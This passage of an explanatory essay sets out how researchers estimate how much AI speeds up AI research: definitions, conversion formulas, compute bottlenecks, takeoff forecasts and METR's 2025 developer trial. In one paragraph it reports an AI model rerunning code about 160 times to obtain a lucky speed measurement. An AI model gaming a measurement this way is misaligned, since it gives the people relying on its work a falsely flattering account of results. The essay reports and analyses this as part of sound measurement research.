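# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI researchers

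## What the progress multiplier is and why it is hard to observe

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how much faster AI improves because AI researchers use AI in their research and development (R&D). Forecasters need it to estimate how soon AI could drive its own development. Nobody measures it directly, and the figures people use instead vary widely. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, experienced software developers worked at about 0.84x their usual speed when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In April 2026, technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated their own productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4x. When Anthropic reported this figure, it also estimated that AI was making the company's overall progress less than 2x as fast.

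These estimates could all be right. The 0.84x is a speed-up factor, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so an hour's work took those developers about 71 minutes with AI. The 4x is people's opinion of how much more they get done, given after more than a year of newer models. Only the last estimate concerns the progress of a whole company, as the multiplier does, and Anthropic calculated it from the 4x.

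### The definition

The term comes from a scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, built around a fictional company they named OpenBrain. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without, and the authors call this a progress multiplier of 1.5. In general:

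progress multiplier = research progress in one week with AI ÷ research progress in one week without AI

A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Below 1, it gets in the way.

"Progress" here means software progress, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods. The multiplier excludes gains from training AI with more computing power ("compute"). Kokotajlo and colleagues think software accounts for about half of current AI progress. If so, doubling the pace of software progress while compute grows as before would speed up overall AI progress by only about 50%.

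Some other measures of acceleration count compute, and they are easy to confuse with the progress multiplier. A forecasting study, METR (2025), used "effective compute", roughly the factor by which a company would have to increase computing power to match a newer model while keeping the older model's algorithms. The study asked about a world in which a year's worth of past progress happens every four months. A company could in principle reach that pace by buying enough chips, without any help from AI.

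The multiplier also covers all parts of research, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It measures speed relative to human researchers working without AI. Suppose those researchers would halve the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only for a while. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five or ten more halvings, researchers with AI would run out of the same improvements within weeks.

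### What AI researchers do all day

AI helps researchers most visibly with coding, but coding is only part of the job, and it is hard to say how large a part. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI company staff and outside experts, found little research on what the work consists of. The report divides the work roughly by role. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and build datasets. Both also talk with colleagues and read other people's work.

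Research also involves waiting, because testing an idea often means training a model, which ties up expensive chips that other teams also want. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at an AI company in which one big training run takes most of the compute. The teams share the rest, each doing about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. While one team writes code or debates its last result, the chips run other teams' experiments.

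Suppose a team needs five days to test an idea, two for coding and three for running the experiment and interpreting the result. If the coding took no time, the test would still take three days, a speed-up of about 1.7x. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a future AI that makes coding about 100x faster, and guess that research as a whole would go 5x faster. Much of that 5x comes from using the faster coding to get more out of the chips. A company could concentrate its compute on its most important project, since the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended. Its AI systems could also check every experiment for bugs before launch and stop the hopeless ones early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for each of these effects to get 5.8x, then rounded down and said the true figure could be much higher or lower.

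Research speed also depends heavily on which experiments people choose. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being as good as its median. The median answer was 6.25x. For judgment about experiments alone, which researchers call "research taste", the median was 3.25x. The sample is small, but if these answers are even roughly right, an AI that wrote no code but picked better experiments could speed up research a lot, and timing people at coding would not measure that speedup.

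Counting experiments can also overstate progress. Anthropic describes an employee asking Claude Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the useful work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

### What a takeoff model does with the number

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* uses a simple one. It picks a milestone, estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it with no AI help and no additional compute, and divides that time by the multiplier. If unaided humans would need six years, a steady multiplier of 1.2 reduces that to five years, and a steady multiplier of 2 reduces it to three.

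Better AI raises the multiplier, which brings the next improvement sooner, which raises the multiplier again. But each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows this feedback. So a forecaster wants to know the multiplier's current value, which sets the starting pace, and how fast it is rising, which determines how soon AI research begins to accelerate itself.

In the scenario the multiplier goes from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast picks up in March 2027, when they assume the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding of the company's best engineer, only far faster and in many copies. These are their median guesses from that point on:

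| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, humans alone | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The calendar times stay short because the forecasters assume that the multiplier grows faster than the difficulty does, and the whole forecast depends on this assumption. The estimate of 95 years in the third row has an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The forecasters say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and in December 2025 they published a new model to replace it.

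Other modelers set the problem up differently. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two earlier takeoff models split AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute it takes to get from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead measures results in years of AI progress, giving about a 60% chance that three or more years of progress would fit into one year and about a 20% chance that ten or more would.

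Even a good measurement of today's multiplier would leave open how AI progress will unfold. Toner and colleagues describe one path on which AI gives researchers an early boost of perhaps 20% that grows to 10x and then to 1000x, and another on which automation keeps spreading but capabilities level off early. A 20% boost today is consistent with both paths. A series of measurements over time, all made in the same way, would help to tell them apart.

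The number has a more immediate use in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI that speeds up progress so much that two years' worth happens in one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research's response to the April 2026 figures, takes this to mean total progress, including the part that comes from more compute. On that reading, a software multiplier of 2 would not be enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's "below 2x" is also of little use to a forecaster, because it is as compatible with 1.1 as with the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026.

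### The missing comparison

The progress multiplier divides what a company achieved with AI by what it would have achieved over the same period without it, and only the first can be observed. To measure the other for a given year, the company would need a copy of itself, with the same people and chips, that did the year's research without AI. No frontier company runs such a copy, and none is likely to give up AI for a year, because competition pushes them all to automate as fast as they can.

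It is also unclear what the copy would be allowed to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it use AI in fixed roles, such as the subject of experiments or a source of artificial training data, but not to choose experiments, write their code or improve the training process. Applying this rule would mean separating permitted from forbidden uses within companies' ordinary work. Toner and colleagues report that companies already use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. It is also hard to decide how many people the copy should employ, because a company with good AI may hire fewer people. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore give the copy the workforce that past growth would have produced, which can't be observed either.

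People also do different work when they have AI. At the July 2025 workshop, an employee of a frontier AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Counting the time he would have needed to build a thousand by hand would greatly overstate the time AI saved him, because without AI he would have built a few or done something else. The multiplier depends on how much sooner the next model improved because of those environments, which can't be determined from his timesheet or his own impression.

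### Trials, surveys and other stand-ins

Since nobody can run the full comparison, researchers run smaller ones. In a randomized trial, they decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that on average the two groups differ only in whether AI is allowed. This is the best available protection against a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Researchers can run such a trial on tasks that last hours, but not on a company's research over a year.

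Trial results come with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that shows how far off it could be by chance. Researchers construct a 95% interval by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval for a speed-up factor runs from 0.9x to 1.3x, the data fit both a slowdown and a speed-up. *Takeoff Forecast* gives ranges that look similar, but they express the authors' uncertainty, and most are not based on a sample of data.

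A self-report is a person's own estimate of how much AI helps. Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover kinds of work that are hard to put in a trial, but people may misjudge the effect or interpret the question differently. Anthropic's 4x is the geometric mean of many self-reports. The geometric mean of two answers is the square root of their product, so 2x and 8x average to 4x, where an ordinary average would give 5x. This limits the influence of a few very large answers, but it doesn't correct for differences in how people interpret the question. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic did not publish the wording of its question. A person could answer 4x to mean "This week's work would have taken me four times as long without AI" or to mean "AI is worth as much to the company as having everybody work four times as fast", which is a much stronger claim.

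Besides trials and surveys, researchers estimate time savings from transcripts of people working with AI, count the code programmers write and the software they release, and check whether AI models are improving faster than before. The last approach comes closest to measuring the quantity in the definition, but models can also improve faster for reasons other than AI's help, such as more compute or a person's good idea. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its compute. They expect no single measure to follow automation or its effects perfectly, so they recommend reading the measures together. They also note that a trial takes significantly more effort than a staff survey, so a company short of time will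 usually choose the survey.

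## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

Most of these stand-ins measure how much faster people do particular tasks, or how much more they think they get done. Turning such a number into the progress multiplier takes three conversions: from tasks to a person's output, from coding to all research labour, and from labour to software progress. A fourth gives the pace of AI progress overall, including the part that comes from more compute. The formulas are simple, but each depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Errors carry through to forecasts. For example, the AI Futures Project has anchored a version of its model to today's uplift and how fast that uplift doubles.

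Suppose AI makes coding 3x faster, and coding is half of what AI researchers do. Under mid-range assumptions, AI progress overall would be only 1.11x as fast.

### From tasks to a person's output

Because people do different work once they have AI, their speed-up depends on which list of tasks one times. In May 2026 METR defined three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** = time that a typical pre-AI day's tasks take without AI ÷ time the same tasks take with AI
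- **Uplift on new tasks** = time that a typical day's tasks with AI would take without it ÷ time they take with AI
- **Value uplift** = value of what the person produces with AI ÷ value of what the person produces without AI, in the same working time

METR gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

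The old list took eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 1.33x (+33%). The new list takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 1.5x (+50%). The value uplift depends on how a day's output is valued. METR uses the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so producing more of one adds less and less value unless the other grows too. By this measure, the day's value rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x (+41%).

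The gaps widen when AI has a larger effect on how long a task takes. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. An engineer who divides ten hours evenly between the two goes from five documents and one pull request to five of each. The old list takes six hours with AI instead of ten, a speedup of 1.67x (+67%). The new list takes ten hours with AI but would have taken thirty without it, a speedup of 3x (+200%). Neither figure equals the engineer's gain in output, the value uplift, which is 2.24x (+124%). Two careful researchers could time this engineer with the same tool and report different speedups because they used different lists.

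The order is the same in both examples:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer could use the time AI saves to do more of the old mix of tasks. That alone would raise value by the uplift on old tasks, and changing the mix can only improve on it, so the true gain is at least that large. An engineer without AI could match the new output by doing all the new tasks by hand, which would take longer by exactly the uplift on new tasks. But some other mix might be worth just as much and take less time, so the true gain can't be larger than the uplift on new tasks.

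Economists know this result from measuring the cost of living. When prices fall, a calculation based on what people bought before the fall understates how much better off they are, because it leaves out what they gain by switching to the things that got cheaper. A calculation based on what they bought after the fall overstates it. METR traces the inequality to the economist Konüs's 1924 work. Here, the time a task takes plays the role of its price.

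The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that AI doesn't slow any task down, that people divide a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it, and that value scales with output, so doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR adds that people must know how much AI helps with each task.

Real people often don't know how much AI speeds up each task. They may also use a tool that slows them down today because they expect to get better at it. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks. METR says that such complications could reverse the order. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that AI is excellent at debugging might start debugging all day. AI would then barely speed up the new mix of tasks, though it would have sped up the old mix a lot.

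Work that people would never have done without AI is a worse problem for measurement. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and gets much less value from it than the time savings suggest. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which suggests that AI may be like a change that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. A Toyota buyer who switches to a Cadillac gets a nicer car, but gains less than the old difference in price.

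Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from their own lives. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes, so his uplift on these tasks is enormous. But he had built almost no apps before, which shows he didn't think they were worth months of his time. In such cases, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common with AI and partly explain why workers say they feel 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

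A study that estimates how long the work people did with AI would have taken by hand measures uplift on new tasks, so its result is more likely to be too high than too low. A study that fixes the list of tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be available comes closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, but only if the participants haven't already adjusted their work to AI.

### From coding to all research labour

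Now suppose that the 3x for coding is sound, in the sense that researchers really do their old coding tasks in a third of the time. Coding is half of their work, and AI doesn't help with the rest. If they need the same proportions of coding and other work as before, their overall uplift is

labour uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/g)

where s is the share of time that coding took before AI and g is the speed-up on coding. With s = 0.5 and g = 3, this comes to 1.5x. The formula is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer program runs when they speed up only part of it. The part they leave alone sets a ceiling, which is 2x in this example even if coding takes no time at all.

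The result also depends on the share of the work that is coding. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's analysis of the uplift at Anthropic, uses 50% because that is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He says he is quite uncertain about it. The example also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other half 1.3x faster, the labour uplift would be 1.81x instead of 1.5x.

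Amdahl's law leaves out one thing researchers can do, which is to change the proportions. When coding is cheap, they might build a quick prototype instead of arguing about whether an idea will work. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The constant-elasticity formula, which Cunningham sets out for this purpose, covers the whole range:

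labour uplift = ((1 − s) + s × g^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between coding and all other work, and the formula assumes that people divide their time to maximize output. As ε approaches 0, coding can't replace any other work and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As ε approaches 1, the formula becomes g^s, and people spend the same share of their time on coding as before. If coding could replace all other work, people would only code, and their uplift would be g.

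METR's engineer fits this formula. The square-root rule has an elasticity of 1, so a 2x speed-up on half of the work gives an overall speed-up of √2, or 1.41x. Amdahl's law gives 1.33x for the same engineer, which is the uplift on old tasks.

The table gives the labour uplift for the running example and for Cunningham's example of a 5x speed-up on tasks that take 10% of a person's time.

| Elasticity of substitution | 3x on half of the work | 5x on 10% of time, share from before AI | 5x on 10% of time, share from after AI |
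|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.50x | 1.09x | 1.40x |
| 0.5 | 1.61x | 1.12x | 1.26x |
| 1 | 1.73x | 1.17x | 1.17x |
| 2 | 2.00x | 1.40x | 1.09x |

The last two columns differ because people change how they spend their time once they have AI. With an elasticity of 2, someone who spends 10% of the day on the sped-up tasks after getting AI spent only about 2% on them before, so AI improved a very small part of the old job. If a survey asks about time use only once and doesn't specify whether it means before or after AI, the resulting estimate can be much too high or much too low.

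The change in shares between the two periods would reveal the elasticity. In the running example, researchers who still spend half their time on coding have an elasticity of 1, and researchers who now spend only a quarter have an elasticity near zero. Companies could collect these shares with an ordinary staff survey. Kwa similarly works backwards from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge, and gets a labour uplift of about 2.5x.

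Without such data, people make different assumptions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly do tasks that substitute for other work, because they speed him up on fact checks, literature reviews and charts that he wouldn't otherwise spend time on.

That would make the elasticity in the formula high, but it isn't a reason to expect a high uplift. Cunningham warns against using one constant elasticity when time savings are large, and illustrates the problem with gold. If someone invented a way to turn lead into gold, and the price of gold fell by 99%, a person who used to buy no gold might spend 1% of their income on gold goods. That gold would have cost their entire income at the old price, so they seem twice as rich, but in fact they have replaced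 some steel and bronze with gold. Gold only competes with steel when it is very cheap, so a single elasticity can't describe both the old market and the new one. The same may be true of AI-written code.

The example will use the 1.5x from Amdahl's law, which is cautious if researchers did their old coding tasks 3x faster. If the 3x was measured on a new list full of Cadillac tasks, even 1.5x may be too high.

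### From labour to software progress

A company whose researchers all work twice as fast will usually make more progress than a company with twice as many researchers. Forecasters call everyone working faster serial uplift. Parallel uplift is equivalent to having more people working at the old speed.

Each added person helps less because some steps have to wait for others. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives the example of improving a robot factory. Engineers have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, probably several times. Extra engineers can't remove this waiting unless the company has a tool, such as an accurate simulator, that lets them test many ideas at the same time. People on large teams also duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

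A simple way to convert between the two is

serial uplift = (parallel uplift)^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. The *AI Futures Model* uses a square root, λ = 0.5, so a company with four times as many researchers gets as much done as if its original staff worked twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume that extra people help less as a company grows. They use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. On these numbers, five times as many people are worth about a 3x speed-up at the small company, and the large one needs fifty times as many people to get the same effect.

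So a labour uplift figure is of little use without knowing which kind it is. The 1.5x in the example is serial, because each researcher gets through a week's work 1.5x as fast. If a manager had instead said that AI was as useful as having 1.5 times as many researchers, the equivalent serial uplift would be only the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22x.

Neither kind of uplift describes AI help literally. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's 4x figure points out that people who magically worked faster would still write less code than people working at normal speed with AI, because writing code by hand would still be laborious. They would do more of other things instead. A serial uplift of 4x therefore means that AI is worth as much as a fourfold increase in everyone's speed, though the company's output might look quite different in the two cases.

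The next problem is compute for experiments. Many forecasters combine it with labour like this:

research input = (serial labour)^α × (compute)^(1 − α)

The exponent α states how much labour matters. A 1% increase in labour raises the research input by about α%. Because the progress multiplier compares two worlds with the same chips, compute cancels out:

progress multiplier = (serial labour uplift)^α

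With α = 0.5, the 1.5x in the example gives a progress multiplier of 1.22x. Kwa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts α at roughly 0.55. At that value, researchers would have to work about 3.5x as fast to double the pace of software progress.

One way to estimate α is to look at budgets. If an extra dollar for researchers bought more progress than an extra dollar for chips, a sensible company would move money from chips to researchers until the advantage was gone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent on an input then equals its share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this argument to research in general and gets 0.7, because labour makes up around 70% of R&D spending in US figures. AI companies buy far more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite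 an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, which would put α nearer to 0.33. This method assumes that companies know what their researchers and chips are worth to them, and it describes small changes around the current budget.

#### How tightly compute binds

Using a fixed exponent means assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Progress then keeps rising as labour grows, however few chips there are. People who expect a compute bottleneck think the elasticity is below 1, in which case adding labour alone can raise progress only up to a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law.

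If labour and compute matter equally at today's levels, the general formula is

progress multiplier = (½ × L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is the serial labour uplift and σ is the elasticity between labour and compute. It looks different from the formula for coding because researchers can move their hours from coding to other work, but can't turn spare hours into chips.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that tight limits are the natural guess. There is no good estimate of σ for AI research, but complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, and one study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. With σ = 0.7 in the formula, even infinite labour gives a progress multiplier of only about 5x.

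In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and staff can replace each other in AI itself. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over these years, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that the companies could easily use compute in place of staff.

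They then considered that researchers may need a given number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than a given amount of compute. Those models keep growing, so each such experiment has become more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

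The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Training runs may be classified differently in the two figures, but the figures are very far apart. Cunningham and colleagues call the elasticity results inconclusive.

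*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes, from the limited data available, that AI software could not drive its own explosive growth if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it is unclear whether they do.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue for looser limits with a thought experiment. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but only a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If compute were nearly all that mattered, losing so much labour would make little difference, but most people feel that it would make a large one. AutomatedCorp has 50 years of working time for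 every year at NormalCorp, 50 times as many staff, and only world-class researchers. Greenblatt thinks its advantage over NormalCorp should be at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, and his best guess is a 20x speed-up.

One objection is that cutting an input can hurt more than increasing it helps. A farm with a hundredth of its water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water does little for the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much here, because the compute available to researchers has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so today's balance between people and chips is unlikely to be special. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the elasticity is, and the 20x is still a guess.

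AI researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. But they also thought that AI could get many more insights out of the same compute by designing experiments better, choosing projects better and working at smaller scales. Their estimates of overall AI progress in this scenario ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace.

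Much of this disagreement hardly matters for today's multiplier. With a labour uplift of 1.5x, the formula above gives 1.21x at an elasticity of 0.7, 1.22x at 1, and 1.24x at 2.58. Only elasticities close to zero give a much lower multiplier, such as 1.08x at 0.1. With a labour uplift of 100x, elasticities of 0.7, 1 and 2.58 give about 3.7x, 10x and 35x. The dispute over the compute bottleneck is mainly about what happens once AI does most of the research, and measuring today's uplift will do little to resolve it.

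#### Ideas that get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how steeply the returns to research diminish by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the inputs to research grow. They assume both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. A return above 1 means progress could speed itself up, provided AI supplies the labour and limited compute doesn't hold it back.

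These figures affect later progress, because a one-time gain in labour speeds up progress only for a while unless AI keeps improving. They don't enter the conversion from 1.5x to 1.22x, which compares two groups of researchers starting from the same point.

### From software progress to overall progress

The last step adds the growth in training compute. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and when two factors multiply, their growth rates add, if one measures growth in doublings per year. Overall progress is then a weighted average:

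overall speed-up = f × (progress multiplier) + (1 − f)

where f is software's share of normal progress. The compute part keeps its usual pace, so it counts as 1. With f = 0.5 and a progress multiplier of 1.22x, AI progress as a whole goes 1.11x as fast.

One half is a fair guess for software's share, but estimates vary. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 3x a year, for the initial training of models alone, to 10x a year, for the whole process of making them. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year. If we take 4.5x for compute, software's share is between about 42% and 60%, and the overall speed-up in the example is between 1.09x and 1.14x.

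Adding the parts like this assumes that better software helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Without enough compute for runs that large, faster software research would improve AI's capabilities less than the formula predicts.

Compute growth also makes it harder to identify AI's contribution afterwards. Kwa notes that research compute is tripling every year, and that with a compute exponent of 0.45 this alone raises the research input by about 1.6x a year. Software progress could therefore speed up even at a company whose AI tools were useless. AI may also contribute to compute growth, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, but the progress multiplier excludes this effect by definition.

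The next table shows how much the example's result depends on the labour exponent. As before, coding makes up half of the work and gets 3x faster, which makes labour 1.5x as fast overall. Software still makes up half of progress.

| Labour exponent | Basis | Progress multiplier | Overall speed-up | Labour uplift needed to double software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Salaries as a share of training costs | 1.14x | 1.07x | 8x |
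| 0.5 | The running example | 1.22x | 1.11x | 4x |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's estimate | 1.25x | 1.12x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | Labour's share of US R&D spending | 1.33x | 1.16x | 2.7x |
| 1 | Compute doesn't matter | 1.50x | 1.25x | 2x |

The earlier choices affect the result about as much. If researchers can easily replace other work with coding, at an elasticity of 2, labour goes 2x as fast and the overall speed-up is 1.21x. If the 1.5x is a parallel uplift, the overall speed-up is only 1.05x. Even the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, if taken at face value as a serial uplift, would become a progress multiplier of 2x and an overall speed-up of 1.5x. Anthropic made its own conversion but has not published the method.

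The same formulas also give the labour uplift needed for a target pace of progress. Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a progress multiplier of 3x, which requires a labour uplift of 9x if the exponent is 0.5. A coding tool alone could never give that uplift to researchers who spend half their time coding, because Amdahl's law limits them to 2x however fast the tool becomes.

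## METR's 2025 trial that found a slowdown

These conversions need a measured speed-up, such as the 0.84x from METR's randomized trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they were allowed to use AI. But after the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

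The trial measured the effect of AI tools from early 2025. The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the work in February and March, when these were leading tools. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praises the trial for using up-to-date models, because many studies of AI coding rely on older ones. The tools have changed a lot since, and by February 2026 METR (2026) thought that newer ones were probably speeding up open-source developers.

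### From a to-do list to an estimate

METR sought regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, METR kept about 20 who had a long record on their project and time to take part, and 16 of them supplied the data. These 16 had worked on their repository (the project's shared collection of code) for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included two popular machine-learning libraries, scikit-learn and Hugging Face's transformers, and a compiler for the programming language Haskell.

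Each developer first listed real issues (bug reports, feature requests and other planned work) that they wanted to complete for their projects anyway. METR asked for issues that would take two hours or less where possible, so developers split up bigger ones. They then forecast how long each issue would take them with and without AI.

Next, METR flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. Developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. When it was forbidden, they couldn't use any generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could still search the web. Because the list of issues came before the coin flips, the trial comes close to measuring uplift on old tasks.

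The developers worked through their issues in any order they wanted. When they finished one, they submitted a pull request, which another developer usually reviewed, and then made any changes the reviewer asked for. They reported how long they actively worked before and after the review, leaving out the days spent waiting for a reviewer. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times and whether they followed the rules. METR paid them $150 an hour and decided against a bonus for each finished issue, which might have tempted them to split issues into smaller pieces or submit worse code.

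The simplest way to analyze the times would be to divide the average with AI by the average without it. That gives 34% more time with AI, but the comparison is a little unfair. By chance, the AI-allowed issues were somewhat harder: developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the other issues. Becker and colleagues adjust for difficulty with a regression, a method that finds the formula that best fits the data:

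log(T) = α + β × A + δ × log(F) + ε

T is the time the issue took. A is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. F is the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and β measures the difference in time between issues with and without AI that had the same forecast. The forecasts can't bias this comparison, because developers made them before they knew which issues would allow AI.

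Since the formula uses logarithms, β describes a ratio. β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, so an issue took 1.19 times as long with AI. The speed-up factor is the inverse, 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. Logarithms also keep a few very long issues from dominating the result, because an extra hour on a one-hour issue counts as much as four extra hours on a four-hour issue. Converting β to a ratio of average times assumes that AI doesn't make the times more erratic. If AI usually saved a few minutes but sometimes wasted half a day, the true increase in average time would be larger than the 19% calculated from β.

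The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, or 0.98x to 0.72x the speed. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no effect to a large slowdown, but not with a speed-up for these developers on this kind of issue.

Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation in several ways to see whether one of their choices had produced the slowdown:

| Calculation | Change in time with AI | Speed-up factor |
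|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% | 0.84x |
| Plain averages, with no adjustment for difficulty | +34% | 0.75x |
| Without 25 early issues that METR randomized by another method | +20% | 0.83x |
| Only developers who met their commitment to finish all their issues | +21% | 0.83x |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% | 0.81x |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times, where usable | +25% | 0.80x |
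| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | +14% to +23% | 0.88x to 0.81x |

All of these calculations show a slowdown. But they use data from the same 16 developers and mostly the same issues, so their agreement can't show whether those developers happened to be unusual.

### What the developers thought had happened

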